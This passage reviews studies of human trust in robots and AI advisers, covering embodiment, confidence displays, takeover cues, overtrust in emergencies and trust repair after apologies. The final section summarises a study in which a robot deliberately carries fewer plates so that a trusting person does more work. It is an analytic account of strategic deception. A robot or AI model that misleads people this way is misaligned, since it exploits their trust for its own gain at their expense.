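Gombolay and colleagues also argue that the robot helped people adjust when the quality of the advice changed halfway through. Participants accepted significantly more bad advice from the computer after a change than before it, but the increase for the robot was not significant. Finding a significant increase only for the computer does not show that the computer and the robot differ. The p-value for the computer (.036) is also one-tailed, and a two-tailed test would give about .07.

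Comparing the robot directly with the computer in the first session after the change is more informative. From the counts in the paper, participants made 14 mistakes in 105 decisions with the robot and 18 in 101 with the computer. A difference of that size would often arise by chance (p is about .4). Gombolay and colleagues report a stronger result from another test (p = .002), but that test compared the computer's error rate after the change with a group of rates that included those from before the change.

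A robot with a body did not lead these professionals to accept bad advice, which is the more useful finding for a supervisor. Gombolay and colleagues had worried that it would, partly because people in earlier experiments had followed a faulty robot during a mock fire. They suggest that experts may be harder to mislead than novices, but they did not test any novices.

Nurses and doctors in the hospital experiment could judge most of the advice themselves, and an occupied room is easy to spot. An offshore supervisor may know less than the robot about a vehicle's battery or the state of a valve, which would make a bad plan harder to recognise. In Stanton and Stevens's shell game, students took a robot's advice twice as often at the hardest level as at the easiest. A face might have more influence when people can't check the advice, but neither the offshore nor the hospital experiment tested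 this.

### Being in the room, and having a voice

The older results that make embodiment look promising are mostly about physical presence rather than a face. In a summary typical of later papers, *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that physical robots drew more trust, enjoyment and empathy than text, voice or virtual agents in earlier work, but that people's preferences also depend on the task.

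In *The effect of presence on human-robot interaction*, Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2008) had people move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a video screen. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. When it was in the room, they gave it more personal space and were more likely to carry out an unusual request. The robot had the same face and body both times, so its presence must have made the difference.

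Gombolay and colleagues describe two similar results. People solving puzzles followed a robot's advice more often when it was physically present, and people ate fewer calories after health advice from a physical robot than after advice from a robot on video or an animated character. All three studies measured behaviour. They are a reason to put a mediator robot on the supervisor's desk rather than on a screen, if the aim is to have its advice followed. But carrying out a strange request because a robot is physically present does not necessarily show good judgement.

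A voice can also affect trust without a face. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley used a driving simulator to compare a normal car, a plain self-driving car and a self-driving car with a name and a voice. People trusted the car with human features more, had calmer heart rates during a simulated accident and blamed the car less for it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust*.

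The smart speaker in the offshore experiment and the computer on the simulated ward also had voices. If a voice accounts for much of the extra trust that human features bring, adding a face to a system that already talks may add little. People may also trust speech more than they should. In *From Delays to Densities*, a study without robots, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) presented uncertain data as speech, text or charts. Participants trusted speech the most, but it sometimes led to risky decisions.

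### Comparisons since 2025

Newer experiments have had mixed results on whether a body helps, partly because they compare different things. In *How Embodiment Shapes Trust and Engagement* (Biswas and Murray, 2026), 71 people played rock-paper-scissors against both a physical Pepper robot and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. In questionnaires, they trusted Pepper significantly more (4.18 against 3.87) and found it more engaging (4.30 against 3.65). Relative to the spread in scores, the difference in trust was about ten times as large as the one Robb and colleagues found between the head and the speaker.

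But Pepper and Alexa differ in more than their bodies. Participants worried more about their privacy with Alexa, and some found it manipulative during the game. Either could lower trust in Alexa. They valued Alexa's predictability and efficiency for getting tasks done. A lively opponent also suits a game, whereas a supervisor dealing with a fire may prefer the efficient assistant.

An animated body made an agent seem less competent in one experiment. In *To Embody or Not* (Wang, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 20 students ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving a plane crash, first alone and then in discussion with an agent that ran on a small language model. In one scenario, the agent was a realistic man on a screen who spoke his replies. In the other, it was a plain text chat. The students rated the on-screen man 3.54 for competence on a 7-point scale, against 4.26 for the text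 chat. His average on a group of qualities that included trustworthiness was also lower (4.51 against 4.88), but not significantly.

Of the 20 students, 8 found the on-screen man useful for the task and 17 found the text chat useful. Six complained that he gave in to their suggestions too easily, and two said the same of the text chat. Wang, Quek and colleagues suggest that flattery seems less sincere when it comes from a friendly human figure. This would be a problem for a mediator robot that runs on a language model. If a supervisor wonders aloud whether to send the other drone and the robot agrees at once, the supervisor loses a second opinion and may think less of the robot.

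The comparison has a serious flaw, though, because the on-screen man always discussed survival in a desert while the text chat was always about survival in the cold, so the scenario could explain the difference. The researchers point out that students in Singapore may know more about coping with heat, which would make it easier for them to notice bad advice about the desert. The on-screen man also spoke, while the text chat was written, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the body from that of the voice. The model the students used often agreed with wrong suggestions, and today's models are far more capable.

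### When the robot shows doubt and people have to decide

None of these comparisons included a social robot that looked thoughtful or unsure while presenting a plan that a supervisor could refuse. Lucas frowned over its explanations, but students' agreement or disagreement with it had no consequences. The simulated scout advised people who had to act, but it expressed its confidence in words.

In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) report a related study that used a physical robot arm with no face. They told 36 people that a factory mishap might have made some pills defective. The robot picked up a box of pills, showed how confident it was that they were fine, and put the box in a package. The participant added a second box and then decided whether the package was ready to ship or needed more testing.

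Half the participants saw the robot's confidence on a small screen attached to the arm, as a grid of pill-box icons with some of them lit up. For the other half, the robot showed it by hesitating. It hovered over the box before picking it up and then carried it more slowly the less confident it was. If c is the robot's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, then

hovering time = 6 × (1 − c) seconds

carrying time = 5 + 5 × (1 − c) seconds

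Schömbs and colleagues studied how a robot shows doubt through what they call "embodied" hesitation. At 20 percent confidence, the robot hovered for 4.8 seconds and took 9 seconds to carry the box. At 95 percent, it hovered for 0.3 seconds and took 5.25 seconds to carry the box. Both groups had the same robot arm in front of them, so the experiment does not test whether having a body makes people trust a robot.

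Each participant dealt with three batches of ten packages. In one batch, the robot was 100 percent confident for every package. In another, its confidence was high (90 to 99 percent) for eight packages and low (15 to 25 percent) for two. In the remaining batch, it was low for eight and high for two.

Participants shipped an average of 8.4 packages when the robot was fully confident, 7.2 when its confidence was mostly high and 1.9 when it was mostly low. Their overall trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three batches (p = .102). A robot's confidence can therefore greatly change what people do without significantly changing how much they say they trust it. Their answers were reasonable, because admitting uncertainty about a box of pills does not make a robot less trustworthy.

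The way the robot showed its confidence also affected how many packages people shipped. People who watched it hesitate shipped an average of 7.0 packages per batch, compared with 4.7 for people who looked at the screen. Those with the screen often set a threshold, such as shipping only when confidence was above 95 percent. Those who watched the arm tended to see it as either confident or not, and seem to have missed finer differences. At 90 percent confidence, the arm hovered for 0.6 seconds, which looks much like not hovering at all.

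Several people also became suspicious when the screen showed full confidence for every box. One said the robot "seemed too confident", and 6 of the 18 people with the screen changed their mind about at least one package in that batch, compared with none of the 18 who watched the arm. People can doubt a confidence score of 100 percent when they see it ten times in a row, whereas ten smooth movements just look like normal operation.

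The experiment cannot show which group made better decisions, because the robot's confidence was scripted and participants never found out whether any pills were defective. Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only when the robot was 100 percent confident. By that rule, people with the screen were too cautious when the robot was fully confident, but they were also less likely to ship wrongly when it was less confident. Extra testing also carried no penalty in the experiment, whereas a supervisor who refuses a plan during a fire loses time.

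Some participants were happy to leave the decision to the robot, and several wanted it to tell them directly whether to ship or test. One assumed that the robot would not have packed a box it had no confidence in. A supervisor could easily make the same assumption about a mediator robot and think it believes in any plan it proposes, whatever its facial expression.

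## Do these cues help a supervisor know when to take over?

When operators can see how confident a robot is, they seem to make better decisions about when to drive it themselves, even if they don't trust it any more. The evidence comes from on-screen indicators. Research on social robots' glances and pauses is mostly about managing whose turn it is to speak.

### Taking a turn and taking control

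Hastie and colleagues suggested that a mediator robot could cue the supervisor to take over control, much as people cue each other in conversation. Conversational cues, though, hand over a turn to speak. People who are about to stop talking usually finish a sentence, let their pitch fall (or rise, for some questions) and look back at the listener. People who want to keep talking pause mid-sentence, keep their pitch level, say "um" or look away. Listeners combine these signals and often reply within a fraction of a second. Robots can use some of the same signals. For example, Andrist and colleagues' NAO robot looked away to keep its turn.

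Taking control of a vehicle is harder than answering a question. A supervisor can answer as soon as the robot stops talking, but to take over, they have to notice that something is wrong, find out what the vehicle is doing, decide that they can do better, and send a command in time. Misjudging when to take over also has worse consequences than briefly talking over someone, because the supervisor either spoils a sound plan or lets a bad one continue.

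The two kinds of cue can conflict. A robot that is unsure of its plan might look away and say "hmm", which in conversation means "don't interrupt me yet". The supervisor would then hold back just when an interruption could be most useful. If the robot looks back at the supervisor and falls silent, it invites a reply, but the supervisor can reply by approving the plan rather than taking over. The gaze experiments counted interruptions of speech and did not include a vehicle that anyone could take over.

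### Showing operators the robot's confidence

The researchers who ran the 2012 slalom experiment later gave operators feedback on the robot's confidence. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) reports that the feedback changed how operators divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of trust.

Yanco, Desai and two co-authors describe the set-up in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016). A physical robot drove along a hallway past five boxes while a remote operator watched through its cameras. A label on each box showed whether to pass left, pass right or turn round. Operators believed the robot read the same directions from barcodes, and their screen showed what it had supposedly read. In fact, the researchers had programmed the route, including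 the mistakes.

As in 2012, operators could switch between full autonomy and shared driving, and the robot's top speed was the same in both modes. They also had to look for four mock victims, which were text labels on the walls. Every 25 seconds, they had to say whether their trust in the robot had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

Each operator made five runs of about 61 metres. The robot was reliable throughout the first run. In the other four, it was either reliable throughout or unreliable for about a third of the course, near the beginning, middle or end. Operators could earn up to $30, of which $20 depended on their performance and speed. They lost points for wrong turns, which also added time, and four wrong turns in one run added seven minutes.

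The operators had a reasonable chance of preventing these mistakes. They could read a label from about 0.9 metres away, and the robot moved at no more than 0.12 metres per second. That left about 7.5 seconds to read the label, compare it with the robot's reading and change modes before the robot reached the box. A sign of low confidence from the robot could prompt them to check the label.

Yanco's slides give the numbers of participants and the main results. Twelve people drove without feedback and 16 with it. Of those 16, eight saw what the researchers called semantic feedback and eight saw non-semantic feedback. Compared with operators who had no feedback, those who had it

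- reported no more or less trust in the robot
- divided control better between themselves and the robot
- had a higher workload
- switched modes more often.

Yanco's advice is to give feedback only when the robot is failing, not when it is working properly.

This result is better for confidence cues than it may look, because a cue meant to prompt timely takeovers succeeds when operators take control at the right moments, whatever they write in a questionnaire. But the extra workload matters because, according to the chapter, overloaded operators may stop switching modes altogether. A supervisor watching several vehicles would have less attention to spare than these operators, who had one.

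The operators without feedback were 37 years old on average and those with it were 22, so age or experience with game controllers could explain some of the difference in switching. With only 12 people in one group and 16 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Feedback could therefore have changed trust noticeably without the researchers detecting it. In a project report reproduced on the grant database Grantome, the team wrote that status feedback "can improve trust" but increases workload. That is hard to reconcile with the slides, although the report covers several experiments.

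Yanco's advice also depends on the robot detecting its own failures. In the experiment, the researchers decided in advance where the robot would go wrong. If a robot in the field misreads a sign and doesn't detect the error, it will give no feedback, and a supervisor who is used to hearing only about failures will assume that the robot is working correctly.

### Following trust as it changes

Desai and colleagues asked operators about their trust every 25 seconds during a run, plotted the answers as a curve, and used the area under it as their measure of trust. They found that an early drop in reliability lowered operators' trust in the robot in a way that the usual questionnaire after the run did not show. They also found that trust is slow to change.

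Some of the effect of early drops may come from the area measure itself. Suppose an operator answers 20 times, each "decreased" lowers the curve by one point, and trust never recovers. If the operator answers "decreased" at questions 5 to 8, the curve stays at −4 for the rest of the run and the 20 values add up to −58. If the same answers come at questions 17 to 20, the total is only −10. Trust ends at the same level both times, so a questionnaire after the run would show no difference. The area measure is still useful, because an operator who distrusts the robot for most of a run has more time to act on that distrust. But it doesn't show that an early failure lowers trust more at the moment it happens.

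When a person and a robot share control, the person's trust should ideally follow the robot's performance from moment to moment. A short companion paper, *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013), describes measures of how well the two match. A system could use these measures to detect misplaced trust and try to correct it, for example by warning an operator whose trust is rising while the robot is making mistakes.

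A rise in trust can be a bad sign. The Grantome report also found that operators trusted the robot more when the team reduced the operators' situation awareness (their knowledge of what was going on around the robot). A mediator robot could have the same effect by accident. If its summaries are pleasant and the supervisor looks at the cameras less, trust may go up because the supervisor sees fewer problems.

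### Warnings before and after a failure

A warning is most useful if it comes while the supervisor can still prevent the failure. Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues tested this idea in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (2016). In two experiments, some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance and others did not. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that warning signals improve human-robot interaction.

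For a control room, the most important finding is that people had to learn what the gestures meant. Supervisors are trained professionals who can learn this too, so a warning gesture doesn't have to look like anything a worried person would do. But they can learn its meaning only if it comes before poor performance and rarely at other times.

The warnings in the 2012 slalom experiment came only after each wrong turn, too late to prevent it, and few mode switches followed them. Among the people who did switch after a warning, those who had let more earlier warnings pass took longer to react (a correlation of 0.475). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people respond more slowly to an alarm that keeps going off. This may happen even when the alarm is accurate, since these warnings reported real errors.

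False alarms make this worse, and they are hard to avoid when failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails at 4 of 100 easy tasks, and an alarm catches all 4 but also goes off during 10 percent of the tasks that would have succeeded. The supervisor hears about 14 alarms, about 10 of them false. If the robot fails at 25 of 100 hard tasks, the same alarm goes off about 33 times, and only about 8 of those are false. A supervisor who learned to ignore the alarm on easy tasks would be wrong to ignore it on hard ones.

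People may stop responding to alarms after too many false ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* describes work by Yang and Shah at MIT on "likelihood alarms", which show how confident the system is and how urgent the threat is, instead of just "threat" or "no threat". Yang and Shah expected these alarms to reduce the effect. A mediator robot could similarly mention small doubts in passing and save loud warnings for serious ones.

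### When should a robot ask for help?

A robot can also stop and ask the supervisor to take over. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) studied when a robot should do this if the supervisor is busy with another task. In a laboratory, eleven students supervised a simulated robot that picked items off grocery shelves. At the same time, they had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball on a second screen.

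For each item, the robot either tried to collect it or asked for help, in which case the student steered the arm with a joystick. When the robot tried by itself, the student could leave it alone or take over. The robot succeeded 96 percent of the time on easy items and 75 percent on hard ones, where something blocked the direct path. It asked for help at random, 30 percent of the time on hard items and 10 percent on easy ones. The students reported their trust on an 11-point scale after every item.

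Average trust was 7.37 after the robot succeeded, 7.03 after it asked for help, 6.6 after it failed, and 6.17 after the student interrupted it. Asking for help lowered trust much less than failing did. People presumably interrupt when they already have doubts, so the low average after interruptions doesn't show that interrupting caused distrust.

Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a simple model to these ratings. Trust after each item is

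new trust = 0.92 × old trust + b

where b depends on what happened. On hard items, b is 0.78 after a success, 0.52 after a request for help and −0.43 after a failure. If the student interrupts, it is −0.12 whatever the item. The researchers conclude from the positive value for requests that asking for help can repair and increase trust. This is true only when trust is fairly low, because the model also removes 8 percent of the old trust each time. A student whose trust is 5 moves up to 5.12 when the robot asks for help with a hard item, while one whose trust is 7 moves down to 6.96. The two effects balance at 6.5.

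The scoring shows when a request is worthwhile. The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, earned 1 if it asked for help, and earned nothing if the student interrupted. If the student never interrupts, an attempt at a hard item is worth on average

0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points

which is only slightly better than the 1 point for asking. If the student leaves the robot alone with probability p, an attempt is worth 1.25 × p, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.8. On easy items, an attempt is worth 2.72 × p, and the robot should ask only if p is below about 0.37.

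The researchers estimated p from the students' behaviour. For hard items,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)))

where T is trust and G is the student's engagement with the ball task, which runs from 0 to 10 and is roughly their tracking score divided by 10. A student with a trust of 7 who is tracking well (G = 9) leaves the robot alone about 91 percent of the time, so the robot should go ahead. If the same student is tracking badly (G = 5), perhaps because they keep looking at the robot, the figure falls to about 67 percent and the robot should ask. At G = 5, even a trust of 10 gives a p of just under 0.8. On easy items, students nearly always left the robot alone.

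Mangalindan and Srivastava's full method also includes the points for tracking the ball and a five-item lookahead, but it produces much the same rule. The robot never asks for help with easy items. It asks for help with hard items whenever engagement is below 5, and otherwise only when trust is low.

Five new participants then worked with this robot and with one that always tried by itself. The median score was 65.75 with the robot that asked and 57 with the other, and the participants interrupted 16 times instead of 23. With five people, these differences are uncertain. Part of the drop in interruptions also arises because a robot that sometimes asks makes fewer attempts that people could interrupt. Each request led to a takeover, so the participants may have taken control more often in total with the robot that asked.

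The main advantage of a request is its timing. When students interrupted the robot, their tracking score always fell below the 75 percent target. When the robot asked for help, it waited, so they could finish with the ball before picking up the joystick. Not every offshore robot can wait like this. A wheeled robot can usually stand still, but a drone near a fire has limited battery power and may be in danger where it is. The link to a remote robot can also add a delay, from a few hundred milliseconds to several minutes for the Mars rovers. The robot has to ask early enough to allow for the delay and the supervisor's other work.

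People also step in less often when they are busy. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants only had to watch the robot, and the interruption rate was 0.173, compared with 0.095 when they also had to track the ball. A supervisor with many vehicles would probably interrupt even less, which strengthens the case for robots that ask.

However, a robot's uncertainty is not enough to decide when it should ask for help. Zhao's (2026) Carnegie Mellon University thesis, *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, finds that robots' uncertainty only partly agrees with people's judgements of when they need to step in. Zhao argues for adjusting a robot's requests to people's preferences. That should reduce requests that seem pointless, but a robot may also detect a fault that the supervisor can't see, and then it should ask even if the supervisor would rather it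 didn't.

### Glances, alarms and spoken requests

Automated cars raise the same problem when they ask the driver to take the wheel, which engineers call a takeover request. Two useful measures are takeover time, which is how long the driver takes to respond, and takeover quality, which is how well they drive afterwards, for instance whether they brake too hard or swerve. Both matter because a driver who grabs the wheel immediately without looking at the road has a short takeover time but may still crash. Tests of mediator robots also need both measures.

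An online survey in the chapter in Mittu and colleagues' book suggests that people care more about being told of a problem with a self-driving car than about how elegantly the car tells them. In the survey, 355 people rated how much 28 factors would influence their trust in such a car. Indicators of errors or problems ranked fourth, with an average of 5.79 out of 7. The car's ability to communicate well, with good grammar and a wide vocabulary, ranked 26th (4.60), and its looks ranked last (3.01). Respondents had only read about the car, and their ratings don't show how anyone would respond to a warning.

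Supervisors have to be looking to notice a visual cue, but they can hear an alarm or a voice while looking elsewhere. A supervisor who is watching the display can miss a frown or a glance, as many students in the shell game missed the NAO robot's head movements. An alarm is quicker than a spoken request but doesn't explain the problem, whereas the request can name the vehicle, the problem and what the supervisor should do. In Cohen and colleagues' study of a four-legged robot, people predicted the robot's next action far better from speech than from body movement.

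Hastie and colleagues hoped that a robot would give its cues "subtly and naturally". Subtlety is a drawback in a takeover cue, because the supervisor needs to notice it. The takeover experiments don't show whether a robot's glance feels more natural than an alarm. Desai and colleagues compared two kinds of indicator against no feedback, and Mangalindan and Srivastava compared two rules for when the robot should ask for help. Neither used a social robot.

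A cue can also work without being natural. The falling beep in the coin game by Komatsu and colleagues did not resemble anything a person would do, but students still rejected more of the robot's suggestions after hearing it. To compare cues fairly, researchers could have a robot head signal the same doubt at the same moment with a look, a tone or a sentence, while the supervisor is busy with another task. They would need to record how quickly supervisors took over and how often the plan they stopped would have failed, and only then ask which signal felt most natural.

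## How does an overstated display mislead?

A robot that looks more confident than it should leads the supervisor to accept plans that were worth checking. People often follow poor advice from machines, sometimes even after seeing the machine fail. They do this even when the machine has no expressive face, so a confident display adds to an existing problem.

A display can be faulty in three ways:

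- It can be overconfident, showing more certainty than the robot's chance of success justifies.
- It can be uninformative, looking the same whether the plan is good or bad.
- It can show thinking that has nothing to do with how the software made the plan, such as a "hmm" that covers a lost connection.

### What a misleading display costs

Suppose a bad plan wastes 20 minutes. The supervisor can check any plan in 2 minutes, and a check catches every bad plan. If p is the chance that a plan is sound, accepting it unchecked costs on average

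20 × (1 − p) minutes

This is less than 2 minutes only when p is above 0.9, so the supervisor should check any plan that is less than 90 percent reliable.

Suppose the robot looks 95 percent sure of every plan, but only 70 percent of its plans are sound. A supervisor who believes the display expects to lose 1 minute per plan on average by accepting them all, but loses 6. Checking each plan would have taken 2 minutes.

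The 70 percent could be an average, with half the plans 95 percent reliable and the other half 45 percent reliable. If the display showed which plans were more reliable, the supervisor could accept those unchecked, at 1 minute each, and check the others, at 2 minutes each.

| What the display shows | What the supervisor does | Average cost per plan |
|---|---|---|
| 95% for every plan | Accepts them all | 6 minutes |
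| 70% for every plan | Checks them all | 2 minutes |
| 95% or 45%, whichever is true | Checks only the weaker half | 1.5 minutes |

In this example, the supervisor loses only half a minute more per plan with an uninformative display that is right on average than with an accurate one. Overconfidence adds a much larger loss, but only if it changes what the supervisor does. If the robot showed 99 percent for the better plans and 80 percent for the weaker ones, both figures would be too high, but the supervisor would still check the weaker half. If it showed 99 and 92 percent, the supervisor would accept everything and lose 6 minutes per plan again.

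In this example, a robot that looks too unsure wastes less time than one that looks too confident. A supervisor who needlessly checks a plan that is 95 percent reliable loses 1 extra minute, while one who accepts a 45 percent reliable plan unchecked loses 9. Looking too unsure wastes more time when checks are slow. If a check took 8 minutes, perhaps because a drone had to fly out and look, it would be worthwhile only for plans less than 60 percent reliable.

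An accurate display doesn't prevent every kind of overtrust. People can also overtrust a robot by underestimating the harm of following its advice, as Holbrook, Holman and colleagues point out in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. A supervisor who thought a bad plan wasted only 6 minutes would accept a plan with a 70 percent chance of working even if the robot showed exactly 70 percent, because the expected loss would seem to be 1.8 minutes.

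The example also assumes that the supervisor keeps believing the display, but a supervisor who saw three plans in ten fail ought to start checking them.

### Following a robot that has already failed

The fire-evacuation experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe suggests that people can be slow to learn this lesson. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a physical robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that there were 42 volunteers, mostly students. For some, the robot first entered the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.

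Artificial smoke then filled the hallway the volunteers had come in through, setting off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit with red LEDs, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had used earlier had exit signs, but all the volunteers followed the robot, no matter how badly it had performed before. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

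Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. But following it to the back exit was not clearly foolish, since there was smoke the other way. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that the researchers also considered whether participants may have known they were in no real danger, or followed the robot to be polite or to complete the experiment. The researchers did not compare this robot with a plainer one, so the experiment cannot show whether its lights and label made people follow it.

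Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024), in *More Than Trust*, point out that Robinette's team asked participants whether following the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have encouraged them to say yes. Weerawardhana's team instead showed 46 people videos of robots giving instructions and asked whether they would comply, and why. In a fire, 93 percent said they would follow a robot with a humanlike upper body, and 79 percent said they would follow a small box on wheels. When the same robots asked for an identity document, only 25 percent said they would give it to the humanlike robot and 38 percent to the box. The situation affected people's answers much more than the type of robot did.

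Some of the reasons people gave are still worrying, because they aren't evidence that a robot can find the way out. They took smooth movement as a sign that the robot "knows what it is doing", and some thought its broad shoulders made it look like a policeman or a guide. However, these participants saw the robots only on video, and only said what they would do.

Later experiments confirm that people follow robots in emergencies, but provide less evidence that they follow robots that have failed. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues set off a smoke alarm without warning and had robots offer to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 percent of the 112 participants, across several conditions, followed. Wagner worked on both this study and the 2016 experiment, so this is not a fully independent replication. The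 team's *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) describes one condition, in which 12 of 14 people followed a remotely operated robot, but that robot had made no earlier mistake.

Simulations have given mixed results. Robinette's group found in earlier simulations that people did not trust a robot after it made mistakes. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports that people in virtual reality chose exits and trusted the robot much as people did in a real building. The virtual-reality experiment was more immersive, which may explain the difference, but its robot is not described as having failed beforehand.

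### Advice given at random

The clearest test of an uninformative display is a robot that gives random advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play a drone-warfare simulation. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

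In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen. The robot told them it could make mistakes, and used facial expressions and gestures when giving its opinions. When it disagreed, people changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference.

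When the robot agreed with people's answers, they almost always kept them, and their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Their accuracy did not improve, because the robot's agreement contained no information. Viewers of Takayama and colleagues' animated robot also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

The second experiment, with 423 people online, compared the on-screen humanoid with two versions of a plain machine. People changed their answers after 67.9 percent of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9 percent with a plain machine that talked, and 65.1 percent with one that gave its opinions only as text. Most of the overtrust therefore occurred even with the text-only machine. Speech added a few points at most, and a human appearance added nothing further.

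People who changed their answers had been less sure to begin with (about 49 points, against 66 for those who kept them). Deferring to a competent adviser when in doubt is reasonable, but these people had no evidence that the robot was competent. They also never learned which answers were right. A supervisor usually finds out whether a plan worked, but that may come too late to help with the first few.

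### Obeying a robot after noticing its mistake

People sometimes notice a robot's error and go along with it anyway. In *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023), participants prepared two pretend meals with a physical robot arm that handed them the ingredients. Once in each recipe, it handed them the wrong one, such as a mushroom instead of a sausage. The robot gave some participants step-by-step instructions, while it told others that it was still learning and waited for them to ask for each ingredient.

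Participants cooked with the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials when the robot gave the instructions, and in none of 35 when the participants gave them. In four of the nine cases, the participant had not noticed the error. In the other five, the participant pointed it out aloud but used the ingredient anyway. Trust ratings on a questionnaire after the first meal did not differ significantly between the two robots (63 against 58 out of 100), so they were of little use in predicting this difference in behaviour.

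The size of the effect is uncertain. Karli and colleagues excluded five people who had worked with the instructing robot but did not see it as in charge. If none of them had used the wrong ingredient in either meal, the figure would be 9 of 40. People who had just asked for a sausage were also more likely to notice a mushroom, and they had heard the robot say it needed supervision. The ingredients were pretend, so wasting one had no consequences.

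How a mediator robot phrases its proposals could matter as much as its face. "Send the second drone to the north tower" sounds like an order, although the supervisor is in charge. If the robot asked which drone to send before offering its own view, the supervisor would form an opinion first, but answering first did not protect the participants in the drone simulation.

### Can an apology restore trust when the fault remains?

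A robot that shows sadness and apologises after a failure can restore people's trust at least partly, as measured by questionnaires. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked in person with a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen for a face. The robot fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the remaining bricks in the other. In each task it first succeeded and looked happy. It then failed, as the researchers had planned, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

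Students rated their trust after each event on the 14-item Schaefer questionnaire:

| Average trust (0 to 100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

After the apology, students regained 44 percent of the trust they had lost in the first task (8.6 of 19.5 points) and 38 percent in the second. Most of the recovery was in how friendly and communicative the robot seemed, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. After one failure, 90 percent of students said they would give the robot another chance at a similar task, but after two only 63 percent did.

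Naderi and colleagues had no group that saw the failure without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway as the shock wore off. The effect also varied between people, and trust fell further after the first apology among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots. Some of the sceptics said they would prefer immediate action to an apology on a noisy building site under time pressure.

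In the cooking experiment by Karli and colleagues, trust rose after the second meal, although the robot had by then made two mistakes. This time it admitted the error after three seconds and handed over the right ingredient, as it had in the first meal. It then either promised to do better or explained that its vision system sometimes confused foods of the same colour. Trust rose by an average of 9.2 points after the promise and 4.5 after the explanation. Again, no group had a robot that stayed silent both times.

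The explanation helped people decide when to check the robot's work, whereas the promise contained no useful information. A smaller rise in trust may therefore have been the better response. Holbrook and colleagues cite a more striking case, in which a robot that made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike expressions seemed more trustworthy than a neutral version that made no error. The usual explanation is that the reaction made the robot look intelligent enough to notice its mistakes.

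It is useful for a robot to notice its mistakes, if it really does notice them. Eight of the nine cases in which people cooked with the wrong ingredient were in the first meal, when the robot did not admit its error. The robot's admission in the second meal may not explain the whole difference, because participants had more experience of the robot by then, but it came while most of them were still deciding what to do.

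A robot can therefore help the supervisor by admitting an error, but its promise to improve helps only if somebody fixes the fault. In the worked example, a supervisor who has learned to check the overconfident robot's plans loses 2 minutes per plan. If the supervisor stops checking because of an apology while 30 percent of the plans are still bad, the loss rises back to 6 minutes per plan.

### Misleading actions that nobody designed

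A robot can also mislead people because its software has calculated that doing so will help it achieve its objective. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, modelled a person who does not know the robot's objective and assumes that its actions are not meant to influence anyone. If the robot brings only one plate from the kitchen, this person concludes that carrying plates is hard for it.

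In their example, a robot and a person set a table in two rounds. Either can carry up to two plates per round, but they can't both carry at once. Each scores a point for every plate on the table at the end, minus a penalty for their own effort. For n plates carried in one round, the penalty is 0.2n² for the robot and 0.25n² for the person. If the person knows the robot's penalty, the robot carries two plates in each round, and the scores are

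robot: 4 − 0.2 × (2² + 2²) = 2.4

person: 4

With a trusting person, the robot does better by carrying one plate in the first round and none in the second. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates, so the scores become

robot: 3 − 0.2 × 1² = 2.8

person: 3 − 0.25 × 2² = 2

The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short. If the person considers that they might be misled, and already expects carrying to be easy for the robot, they are not fooled and the robot has to carry all four plates.

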